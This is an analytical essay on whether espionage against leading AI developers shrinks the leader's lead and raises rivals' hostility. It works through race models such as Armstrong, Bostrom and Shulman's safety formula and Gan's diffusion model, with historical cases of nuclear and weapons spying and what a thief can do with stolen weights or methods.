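# Espionage in an AI race: does spying shrink the leader's lead and make rivals more hostile?

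## The claim that spying makes an AI race more dangerous

Espionage means obtaining secret information without its holder's permission, on behalf of a state or a company. Foreign governments and commercial rivals want the secrets of the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Stealing them harms the owner, but some writers on AI safety claim that it also harms people who do not care which company or country wins, because it makes the race more likely to end in a disaster for everyone. Critics reply that rivals already expect spying, that the stakes would make them hostile anyway, and that spies may even reduce tension by reporting who is ahead.

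Both camps picture the development of AI as a race. Two or more projects work towards the same powerful technology, each wants to get there first, and work on safety slows a project down. The project in front is the leader, a project behind it is a laggard, and the lead is the distance between them, measured in capability or in the months the laggard would need to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the dangers of racing itself. If every party puts enormous value on being first to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), the world has less time to work out how to control such systems, safety research gets fewer resources, and the parties, presumably the United States and China, find it harder to cooperate on that research.

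### The argument

The argument that spying makes an AI race more dangerous comes from *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021), an essay signed GAA. Most of the essay is a history of the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The lesson for AI comes at the end, and GAA calls it tentative.

The argument starts from the premise that a leader far ahead of its rivals can stop to test, or put its best people on safety for half a year, without being overtaken, while a leader only three weeks ahead cannot. GAA takes this premise from *Racing to the Precipice*, a game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

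Spying then shortens the lead, because a laggard can steal what the leader knows, while the leader has little to gain from stealing from a laggard unless it is behind in some particular area. GAA cites as evidence the Soviet atomic bomb, which by its account came two or three years earlier because of spying, although fewer than one in a thousand Manhattan Project employees were spies.

Spying also makes rivals more hostile. In 1946 the Western allies discovered that the physicist Alan Nunn May had passed nuclear secrets to the Soviet Union, and GAA suggests that the discovery may have lowered the odds of international control of nuclear weapons. Together, the smaller lead and the greater hostility give a person who cares about safety a reason to oppose espionage, even if they have no preference between the project that loses its secrets and the one that gains them.

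That last step conflates enmity with everyday hostility. In the race models, enmity is a number measuring how bad a rival's success would be for you, from 0 (no worse than your own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The Nunn May affair is evidence about everyday hostility, meaning distrust, retaliation and refusal to cooperate. A government can angrily cancel talks without changing its mind about how bad a rival's victory would be. Such hostility may well be dangerous in its own right, since it wrecks agreements, but a model that shows enmity to be dangerous does not establish that.

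GAA acknowledges weaknesses in this argument. In a newer model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, still forthcoming when GAA was written, close races are safer than very uneven ones under some conditions, because a laggard with no other hope of winning may take risks with safety. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft on races between two states, studies the same factors, namely relative knowledge, enmity, and how much safety reduces performance. GAA accepts that close races can be safer but judges that the rise in enmity outweighs this, a judgment that relies heavily on the Nunn May case and others like it. The size of the effect is also uncertain. If progress comes mainly from scaling up existing techniques (the scaling hypothesis), abstract insights are worth less to a thief and computing hardware matters more.

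Defences against spying can also do harm. Secrecy, the most obvious defence, makes AI systems harder for outsiders to examine, and GAA stresses that it tends to last longer than the reasons for it. Background checks may push talented people out of conscientious projects and into careless ones. During the Cold War the United States deported the Chinese-born aerospace engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missile systems for China.

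If spying mostly helps laggards, then stopping it mostly helps the leader, even if the motive for stopping it is neutral. The essay gives this difficulty too little attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Hatz summarises work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals cannot be expected to consider a scheme fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. A laggard told to stop spying for the sake of humanity would probably see the demand as a similar attempt to protect the leader's advantage.

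Toby Ord, another writer in Hatz's review, draws different advice from the same history. Because Soviet spying defeated the Manhattan Project's security, he infers that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos, and that rivals would stay close behind. He therefore advises against counting on the lead that GAA aims to protect, and rejects any plan to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives.

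### Who steals, and what

State espionage is spying on behalf of a government, even when the target is a company, while industrial espionage is spying on behalf of a company. Since private firms do the most important AI research, GAA expects both kinds of spies to target firms and to be motivated by money more than the atomic spies were, most of whom acted from communist conviction and risked prison or death. The two kinds of espionage can be hard to tell apart, because a government can force its citizens or companies to help it, and an employee who passes files to a firm in their home country may think of the act as patriotism.

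An AI company has two kinds of secrets worth stealing. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who has them can run the current model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, so they may help the thief with the next model as well as the current one.

A third route is distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't fit the definition of espionage well, because the stronger model's owner often sells those outputs to anyone. It is still relevant to the dispute because it can also shorten a lead.

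People who think through such races expect theft. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games in which players acted out a contest over advanced AI. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all of them. These games show what players find natural, but they are weaker evidence than the actual behavior of governments.

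### The objections and the replies

A reader disputed several parts of the argument in the comments under GAA's essay. The exchange is short and informal, but it includes most of the serious objections.

The critic questioned whether spying increases enmity, since even allies spy on each other when the stakes are high, and if one side is spying then the other probably is too. The critic saw governments' outrage at catching a spy as a ritual, and thought companies get truly angry but doubted that they compete any harder afterwards. GAA replied that governments do assume they have spies among them, and hardly react when they find one they have already "priced in". The exception, according to GAA, is "a hitherto unsuspected spy in an especially sensitive role", whose discovery probably raises enmity a lot, though how much depends on the government and the situation.

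This reply narrows the claim. If only surprises raise enmity, the effect of spying depends on what the victim already believed, and victims of AI espionage seem to expect a good deal of it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, advises readers to expect close Chinese monitoring of American AI and to treat China as a competent actor with advanced espionage capabilities. An official who already expects this learns little from the arrest of another agent.

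The critic also argued that in a race for a technology this powerful, nearly all the opposition between rivals would come from wanting to own the result, or from believing that an AI loyal to the other side would be worse than one with random goals. The critic called spying "pretty small potatoes" next to those motives. On the models' scale, if enmity is already near the maximum of 1, spying can barely raise it. Spying could raise enmity much more between allied governments, or between two companies in the same city. Another reader replied that espionage does seem to have increased enmity historically, however normal it was, and that in any case the main reason to dislike it is that it shrinks the leader's lead.

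The most serious objection is that a lead makes the leader careful only if the leader knows about it. The critic argued that with perfect secrecy and no spies, a prudent project would have to assume its rival was at least level, and would put as little into safety as it could justify. So people who want a confident, unhurried leader seem to need someone to find out how far along the rivals are.

GAA answered that a project can hide its techniques, its achievements, or both. The Manhattan Project hid both, but one can easily imagine an AI race in which everyone knows roughly how capable each project is and nobody knows the others' techniques. The leader could then see its lead without spying, and spying would only shrink that lead. The critic asked how anyone would arrange honest and credible disclosure of achievements. This is a fair question, because a project can gain by overstating its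 progress to discourage rivals or by understating it to avoid alarming them.

GAA's essay treats knowledge of other projects as a danger in itself, because risk in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is greatest when projects have it, and lists the spread of that knowledge among the harms of espionage. But GAA also agrees that in this model a close race leads projects to cut corners only when they know how they stand. If they don't know, a smaller lead does no harm through corner-cutting. This is awkward for GAA, because the objection that spies shrink the lead then applies only when projects already know about each other's progress.

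Finally, the critic objected that the models leave out most of what a desperate rival could do. A state that believes superintelligence is coming and suspects that another project is well ahead might bomb that project, cut off its supplies, or start a conventional war. Companies can use dirty tricks of their own or lobby governments to shut a competitor down. GAA found this objection interesting but was not sure whether it was correct.

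Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each power's ability to attack the other's AI infrastructure would deter both from a bid for dominance. IAPS notes that a side with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its adversaries' AI work and build up a decisive military advantage. If so, a laggard has reason to fear the long lead that GAA wants to protect, and theft that narrows the lead might remove a motive for attack. But theft could also provoke an attack. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* ranks the loss of weights or critical algorithmic secrets among the most likely triggers of open war, conventional or nuclear, in the late stages of a race.

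The critic also doubted that any game-theoretic model could settle the matter, since leaving out one possible move may ruin it. The other reader objected that this much scepticism would rule out all prediction. The critic then fell back on a more defensible claim, that game theory is brittle and that nobody had so far offered anything else.

### Spying on methods and spying on position

GAA's distinction between techniques and achievements, which the exchange applied to secrecy, also applies to espionage. Spying on methods takes the knowledge or files needed to build a rival's system, which changes the length of the lead. Spying on position reveals how far a rival has got, but not how to copy its work. This leaves the lead unchanged but alters what rivals believe about it, and those beliefs can make the race more or less dangerous.

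Spying can also make a race less dangerous, because a project that wrongly believes a rival is close behind may take unnecessary risks. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns of this and adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI. It recommends that a national AI project devote significant intelligence resources to finding out how close its rivals really are. Some of the methods it suggests, such as estimating the energy use of data centres from grid data, may not require spies.

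Knowing what rivals are doing can also help firms keep a truce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that slow down together, though any of them may defect. The longer the others take to respond, the larger the lead a defector can build and the more tempting defection becomes. By that logic, an informant who helps the others respond sooner makes the truce easier to keep.

But news of a rival's progress can also lead a competitor to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models two laboratories, one of which may have to publish a warning that its system has shown a dangerous capability. Because advanced projects produce such findings more often, the warning is some evidence that the laboratory that issued it is far along. The other laboratory must then decide whether to keep to its schedule or bring its next training run forward. A spy's report could provide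 the same evidence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the possibility that American secrecy could reduce the risk of war by leaving China unaware that the United States was building human-level AI. It also lists measuring the American lead as an open problem.

One spy can both report on a rival's progress and steal its methods. Ted Hall, a physicist who began spying for the Soviet Union at nineteen, claimed decades later that he had at first meant only to let Moscow know that the American bomb project existed. Soviet intelligence files record a broader aim at the time, that the Soviet Union should "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction", and Hall passed on methods of separating uranium isotopes. The two kinds of knowledge also overlap, since a laggard who learns that a technique has worked knows where to look.

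The dispute comes apart into questions that call for different kinds of evidence:

- Does a longer lead make the leader more careful, and does the answer change when enmity is high or when the rivals cannot see each other?
- Which secrets can a spy carry away in usable form, and what skill, equipment and staff must the thief already have?
- How much time did spying save the builders of the Soviet bomb, and how far has industrial espionage closed gaps in productivity?
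- What have rivals taken from AI companies, and how much of the leaders' advantage went with it?
- Does the discovery of a spy make a victim more hostile than the stakes had already made it?
- Which spies has the victim priced in, and which come as a shock?
- Does a clear view of who is ahead slow a race down or speed it up?

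## How the size of a lead and the enmity between rivals affect safety

GAA's case against espionage depends on two claims about races. The first is that a leader takes more care when its lead is long, and the second is that rivals take less care when they dread each other's success. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman derived both claims from a model small enough to work through by hand, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). *AI & Society* published the paper in 2016, and economists who model AI races still compare their work with it.

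### How a lead buys safety

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because the race ends once one team has built its AI.

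Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it has to work out what would tempt the laggard to overtake. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, because it must make up the whole lead by skimping. It then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e): the chance that the leader succeeds, times what that success is worth to the laggard. Overtaking pays if

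s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. If it set its safety any higher than Δ/e, the laggard would take the gamble and win.

Capability and safety share one scale here, which gives Δ a concrete meaning. If a project could save ten months by dropping all its precautions, then a lead of 0.4 is a lead of four months. With that lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. Now let a spy steal two months' worth of knowledge, or let the discovery of the spy raise enmity to 0.8, or both:

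| What happens | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spying | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Theft halves the lead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Enmity rises, lead intact | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Theft halves the lead and enmity rises | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, so the percentages are only illustrations. They show how GAA's argument is supposed to work and how large the effect could be if the model were right.

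The effects of spying also depend on the initial lead and enmity. Theft is harmless as long as the remaining lead is at least as large as the enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, a spy who cuts the lead from 0.9 to 0.5 does no harm, because any lead of 0.5 or more allows full safety. But the leader has then lost its margin, so if enmity later rises to 0.8, the lead of 0.5 allows a safety of only 0.625, and the risk rises from zero to 37.5%. Theft by the third-place team is also harmless unless it moves that team past the one in second, because the leader's safety depends only on its nearest rival.

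All of this assumes that the teams can see each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that cannot, and they get different results.

### Whose enmity counts

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. But the derivation of Δ/e uses only the laggard's enmity, meaning how much the laggard would mind the leader's success. The leader's enmity doesn't affect the result, because the leader is going to win anyway and would rather win than not.

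When a government catches a spy stealing from the leading project, it is the leader who becomes angry. For the risk to rise from 60% to 75%, as in the example, that anger must make the *laggard* more afraid of the leader's victory. It might, because the leader might retaliate or the laggard might expect worse treatment from a victor it has robbed, but GAA's essay does not argue for this.

If GAA's critic was right, the stakes alone put enmity near its maximum. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.9, the risk is about 56%. Raising enmity to 1 adds only about four percentage points, while halving the lead adds 22. When enmity is already this high, almost all the harm of spying in this model comes from the lost lead.

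Enmity in this sense may come more from the technology than from anyone's feelings. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard who each decide whether to race or to observe a moratorium. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. W plays the same role as e, but it depends on what the winner can do with the technology. An espionage scandal would not change what the winner can do, although it might change what the loser expects the winner to do.

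The formula also shows why it matters whether the leader shares knowledge or loses it to a spy. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. Suppose a leader shares enough to halve its lead, so that Δ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the gift lowers the laggard's enmity from 0.5 to 0.2. Safety then rises from 0.8 to 1, even though the laggard has learned as much as it would have from a spy.

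*The IAEA Solution*, a companion model to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, describes a bargain that rivals might make. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, so neither side has to rely on promises. When the rewards of winning are high, though, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. A theft could therefore ruin a bargain by bringing the laggard too close, or make one possible if the laggard had been too far behind to be worth bargaining with.

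### When a close race is safer than a lopsided one

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead never makes the race safer. GAA mentioned an exception, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. It models two states that compete to deploy a risky technology. Each state's understanding of the technology grows over time, partly by luck. Each turn, a state can wait or deploy, and a deployment may win the race, fail without consequences, or cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state that waits long enough to master the technology can deploy it safely, but its rival may have won by then.

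The crucial assumption is that a system is more dangerous when the state deploying it has only just learned to build it than when that state has understood it for some time. A laggard that deploys a system it has only just learned to build therefore takes more risk than it would if it deployed an equally powerful system after catching up.

In a one-turn simplification of the model, suppose the laggard expects to lose if it waits. Losing does it a harm of e, the level of enmity, and a disaster does it a harm of 1. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. The expected harm is e from waiting and 0.1 + 0.6e from deploying, so deploying is better for it if e is above 0.25. A less capable laggard, with a 2% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, deploys only if e is above about 0.83. Higher enmity and a better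 chance of winning both make the laggard more willing to gamble, as they do in the full model.

What theft does then depends on the starting point. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have a real chance, the laggard holds back for as long as it is behind. It starts taking risks only after catching up, and theft that helps it to catch up makes the race more dangerous, as GAA says. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. Theft that closes the gap then makes the race safer, and GAA's argument runs backwards. (At very low enmity both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and the gap does not matter.)

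The critic's own premises fit the second case. If superintelligence makes the rivals near-total enemies and the laggard is a serious competitor, the critic has less reason to worry about spying on these grounds.

However, the race becomes safer only if the laggard draws level, or nearly so. A theft that makes a hopeless laggard capable but leaves it behind makes the race more dangerous, because in the model such a laggard takes desperate risks. The effect also depends on what is stolen. Knowledge makes the laggard safer in this model because it includes an understanding of the risks. A thief who copies a finished system without learning how it behaves can deploy something more powerful but is no better at controlling it. The argument for letting the laggard catch up therefore applies much better to stolen understanding than to stolen model weights.

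Even stolen safety research could backfire. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes an effect called risk compensation. If a technology is so dangerous that nobody would deploy it, making it somewhat safer may persuade a state to try, and the extra deployments can cancel the safety gain. In that situation, a spy who passes on a partial fix could increase total risk.

The two models give different results for leads, but in both, more enmity never lowers the risk. In the formula Δ/e, a higher e reduces the leader's safety, or leaves it unchanged if the lead is large enough. In the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, e measures how bad it is to lose the race. When losing is worse, waiting becomes less attractive and gambling more attractive, and neither state gains a new reason to be careful. A leader that faces a desperate laggard may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.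 The finding compares the safest equilibrium at each level of enmity, so it does not depend on the rivals failing to coordinate.

The result depends on how a government responds to catching a spy, which both models leave out. The government may vet its staff more carefully, guard its secrets better and stop sharing chips or research with the spy's employers. These measures slow the laggard down. Enmity may still be bad on balance, but in practice a spy scandal can lengthen the leader's lead as well as embitter the rivals.

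### Races in which knowledge leaks

Neither of these models includes espionage, so a reader has to represent theft by changing Δ or a state's knowledge by hand. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds leaks into its model of the race. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, a transfer of knowledge from the leader that closes a fixed share of the gap each month. Espionage is only part of diffusion, which can also include published papers and departing employees. In the main scenario, the follower is six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81% of its early progress.

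If the leader now pauses to work on safety, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less left to copy as the gap closes. When Gan halves the rate of diffusion to represent better protection of algorithmic secrets, catch-up time rises to 14.9 months and the probability of a global catastrophe falls by 11.2 percentage points, from about 29% to 18%.

That is the most direct support for GAA's argument in any of these models. But Gan splits the gain into two parts. Slower diffusion reduces the risk by 4.4 points if the leader pauses for the same 12 months as before. The other 6.9 points (the figures are rounded) appear only if the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer rather than to get further ahead.

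The inputs should be treated with caution because Gan takes the main ones, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan infers the 81% share from the follower's assumed lag and catch-up time. In a simpler version of the calculation, the share would be 94% if the lag were four months instead of six, and 58% if it were eight months.

In the model, a follower that is equally far behind but relies entirely on its own research would catch a paused leader in about six months instead of 12. A follower can catch up by copying, but it needs its own research to overtake the leader. A leader that wants to pause therefore has more to fear from a rival with strong research of its own than from one that depends on leaks.

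At the opposite extreme, suppose everything leaks to everyone at once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize. Left to themselves, they cross the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen the crossing to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. Gan shows that the laboratories would slow to the same pace without any rule if each published its findings immediately. No laboratory could get ahead by hurrying, but each would face the full danger that its own research added.

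This seems to contradict the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a lead of zero means no safety at all. The two models differ in what a reckless team gains. In Armstrong's model, two equally capable teams can still beat each other by dropping precautions. In Gan's model of complete openness, rushing gives a laboratory no advantage because its rivals also receive whatever it gains.

Espionage resembles complete openness only slightly, because it is usually late and partial and often runs in one direction. Gan notes that even voluntary publication falls short of complete openness if it is delayed, which restores a head start, or if laboratories keep some research private. Still, the result weakens the idea that leaks always speed up a race. A company that expects rivals to obtain every discovery within weeks has less reason to risk a disaster to make it first.

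Theft can also change the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each one puts a larger share into speed, so stolen knowledge that lets a new competitor join would raise the risk. But extra resources for the existing firms can reduce the risk when there are few of them, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, because a firm with more resources can work on both. If stolen methods reduce the computing power a trailing firm needs, it might put some of what it saves into safety. The model does not include theft, so both inferences about theft are only analogies.

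### Distrust without enmity

The models so far don't represent hostility in the everyday sense, which can grow while e stays the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers a way to model one part of it, the loss of trust.

In a model of two firms developing a technology that may destroy them both, either firm can stop at any time. In the version about trust, each would prefer to stop if the other did, but suspects that its rival may be the kind of firm that never stops, whatever the danger. If that suspicion is strong enough, neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two reasonable firms almost always stop.

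This supports GAA's argument better than enmity does, because distrust can destroy both sides even if neither hates the other. It also narrows the claim to cases where a government believes its rival will never stop, and a government could catch a spy without concluding that. It might take the theft as a sign that the rival will do anything to win, or only that the rival is afraid of falling behind.

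### What the models take for granted

In the models, only one country can win the race, and the danger ends when it does. If the laggard carries on and builds its own AI later, the leader's care protects the world only until then, so a longer lead improves safety much less. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates that with a two-year pause by both countries, the risk of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish makes the other's project harmless, but 79% if both projects run to completion.

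They also assume that the risk of disaster deters the laggard. In the formula Δ/e, the laggard holds back because the leader's careful attempt gives it better odds than its own rushed one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a case in which this deterrent fails. If a catastrophe would hurt all players equally and whoever comes second has no control over the outcome, the harm cancels out of everyone's decision, and even an enormous catastrophe deters nobody. A laggard that thinks this way will race whatever the size of the lead, so no lead gives the leader a safe margin.

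The model also leaves out sabotage and war, as GAA's critic complained. The laggard can respond to a long lead only by cutting its own precautions, so the formula never treats a lead as too long. Armstrong and colleagues present their model as a simple source of insights and suggest refinements such as uncertain capabilities and different levels of enmity between different teams.

The most important assumption for GAA is that a leader uses its lead for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always does, because once it is certain to win, it gains nothing by finishing sooner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader does so if the danger is great enough. It advances somewhat beyond the level that safety research can support, then pauses until safety research or the rival catches up. Theft would help the rival catch up sooner. Whether this does harm depends on how far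 beyond the safe level both firms then are, because tied firms pause if they are close to it and race if they are far beyond it.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, which suggests that rivalry is what keeps them from pausing. But politicians in the leading country have often treated the race as a reason not to slow down. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued in May 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style regulation.

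There is little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices added to the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players who were ahead chose it less often. This fits both the careful leader described by Armstrong and colleagues and the desperate laggard described by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, so it doesn't show whether closing the gap would make a race safer overall.

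The result is also fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test the effects of the level of risk and of players' attitudes to it, and turned to race position after finding no support for those hypotheses. The finding that a lead makes players more cautious was statistically significant in one version of their full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). It also applied to players who had just made a safe choice. Among those who had just made an unsafe one, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, so there was no sign that a lead made them more cautious.

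## What a spy can take and what the thief needs to use it

In the race models, the lead shrinks when a spy delivers a secret. In reality, the laggard must then turn that secret into a working system, and it can fail at several points. The same theft might therefore save one country years of work but give another no benefit.

### From theft to capability

The laggard must first obtain something useful, and a spy inside a large project sees only part of the work. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2019), an article on copying advanced weapons, reports that more than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter. An engineer who defected could supply only a fraction of the project's knowledge. The people who receive a secret must also be willing to act on it. Germany's navy had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903, but German yards kept developing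 obsolete designs until late 1905.

The thief then has to check that the material is genuine and current. A victim that suspects a leak can plant errors, and a genuine document may describe a version its owner has since abandoned. Checking uses up some of the time the theft saved, as it did for the Soviet physicists who received the American bomb design. A trained AI model is easy to check because the thief can run it. A stolen training method is harder to check, because testing it takes computing power and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

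Even genuine documents have gaps. Mauro Gilli told *The Diplomat*, a magazine on Asian affairs, that stolen designs leave out technical details and may contain instructions that outsiders cannot follow. In a modern weapon, slightly too much chloroform in the water used to rinse a new weld can cause a disaster. Even the original owner can lose such details. When the United States needed more of a warhead material codenamed Fogbank, it found few records of the process, and almost everyone who had made the material in the 1980s had retired or left. A thief who had copied those records would have faced the same gaps. According to Gilli and Gilli, recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

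To build anything, the laggard also needs absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled staff and experience from earlier projects that let an organisation use outside knowledge. The spy ring of John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. A laggard can sometimes buy the capacity it lacks. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

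The leader keeps advancing while a laggard reproduces its system. If that takes three years, the laggard reaches the point where the leader was three years earlier, unless it has learned enough along the way to continue by itself.

### Which secrets transfer easily

A finished product is the easiest thing to use but, if it is a machine, among the hardest to copy. China obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. It could study the wreck, but having one wreck did not give it a fleet. A design is easier to carry and shows what to build. The engineering detail on how to build it, such as tolerances, materials and test results, is scattered across thousands of documents.

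Tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice, is the hardest to steal. An employee with thirty years in manufacturing may recognise that one part will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, wrote with colleagues that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". But a rival can still hire people who have this knowledge. Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter, and former Western aircrew have helped to train Chinese pilots, according to Justin Bronk's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI.

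Model weights don't fit this scale, because they are both a finished product and a file. A copy is as good as the original and works at once on suitable hardware, with nothing left to manufacture. Companies that publish their weights have shown this many times. When Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in July 2023, outsiders could run and modify it without Meta's help. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call such a release irreversible, and a theft is no easier to undo.

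The thief still lacks computing power. Each running copy of a model occupies chips, so a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies at the same speed. That matters little if the thief wants one copy to help find weaknesses in software, but a great deal if the leader's strength comes from thousands of copies working together. Military use takes further work because, as Gilli and Gilli argue, a country has to learn by trial and error how to integrate AI into its weapons.

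Weights also reveal little about how to train a better model, because they leave out the data, most of the methods and all the failed attempts. The thief can adapt the stolen model to new tasks, but to get the next model it must do its own research or steal again. This limit matters less as AI does more of the research. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that makes its company's research two to three times faster. A thief could use such a model to speed up its own research, though how much it helped would depend on the chips available for experiments.

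In Pilz and colleagues' model, an AI system's performance depends on how much computation goes into training and how efficiently the algorithms use it. Stealing an algorithmic secret raises the thief's efficiency but doesn't give it more computation. If the secret halves the computation needed for a given result, the thief can train as if it had twice as many chips. In image recognition, researchers found that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, such a secret is worth about nine months of algorithmic progress.

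Such a secret may be short enough to remember, but it is of little use without many chips and the researchers to make it work, because large training runs are difficult engineering projects. It also loses its value if other laboratories discover the same thing, as they often do.

Training data is easy to copy, but a thief has to train a model on it to get any use from it. It is most valuable in specialised fields where good data is scarce. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues did not think data was holding back general-purpose models yet, but they noted that a developer with exclusive access to high-quality data could gain a considerable advantage.

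Chip-making know-how is most like the submarine propellers. A thief who steals a description of a manufacturing process still lacks the machines and the experience of running them, so the theft helps slowly, if at all. Research judgement is the sense of which experiments are worth running and whether a bad result points to a bug or a dead end, and it is almost entirely tacit. Pilz and colleagues observed that, as companies stopped publishing their methods, efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who changed jobs.

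| Asset | Does a copy work at once? | What the thief must supply | What makes it lose value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Chips to run copies | The leader's next model |
| Algorithmic secrets | After testing | Researchers, chips for training | Rediscovery or publication |
| Training data | No | Training methods, chips for training | Better or newer data |
| Chip-making know-how | No | Factories, machines, experienced engineers | The next generation of chips |
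| Research judgement | Only if its holder changes sides | A team and chips to direct | New methods that make old experience irrelevant |

### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli argue that latecomers can no longer catch up cheaply in advanced weapons by copying what others paid to invent. Scholars of international relations have long assumed that they can, and Gilli and Gilli accept that this was true a century ago. But a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the number of possible conflicts between components grows faster than the number of components. A copyist therefore needs far more absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use what it copies, than before. More of the essential knowledge is also tacit and spread across whole organisations.

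In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany, the challenger, had little more than a decade of experience building warships and limited access to British know-how, yet it matched the new type within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, close to Britain's 2.45%.

China had much more help with its J-20 stealth fighter. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also received foreign investment, bought engines, and recruited engineers from Western firms. Even so, the J-20 took about twenty years to enter service, roughly as long as its American counterpart, the F-22. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior, with underpowered engines and flaws in its stealth. It was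 also only modestly cheaper, at an estimated $100–120 million per aircraft against about $143 million for the F-22.

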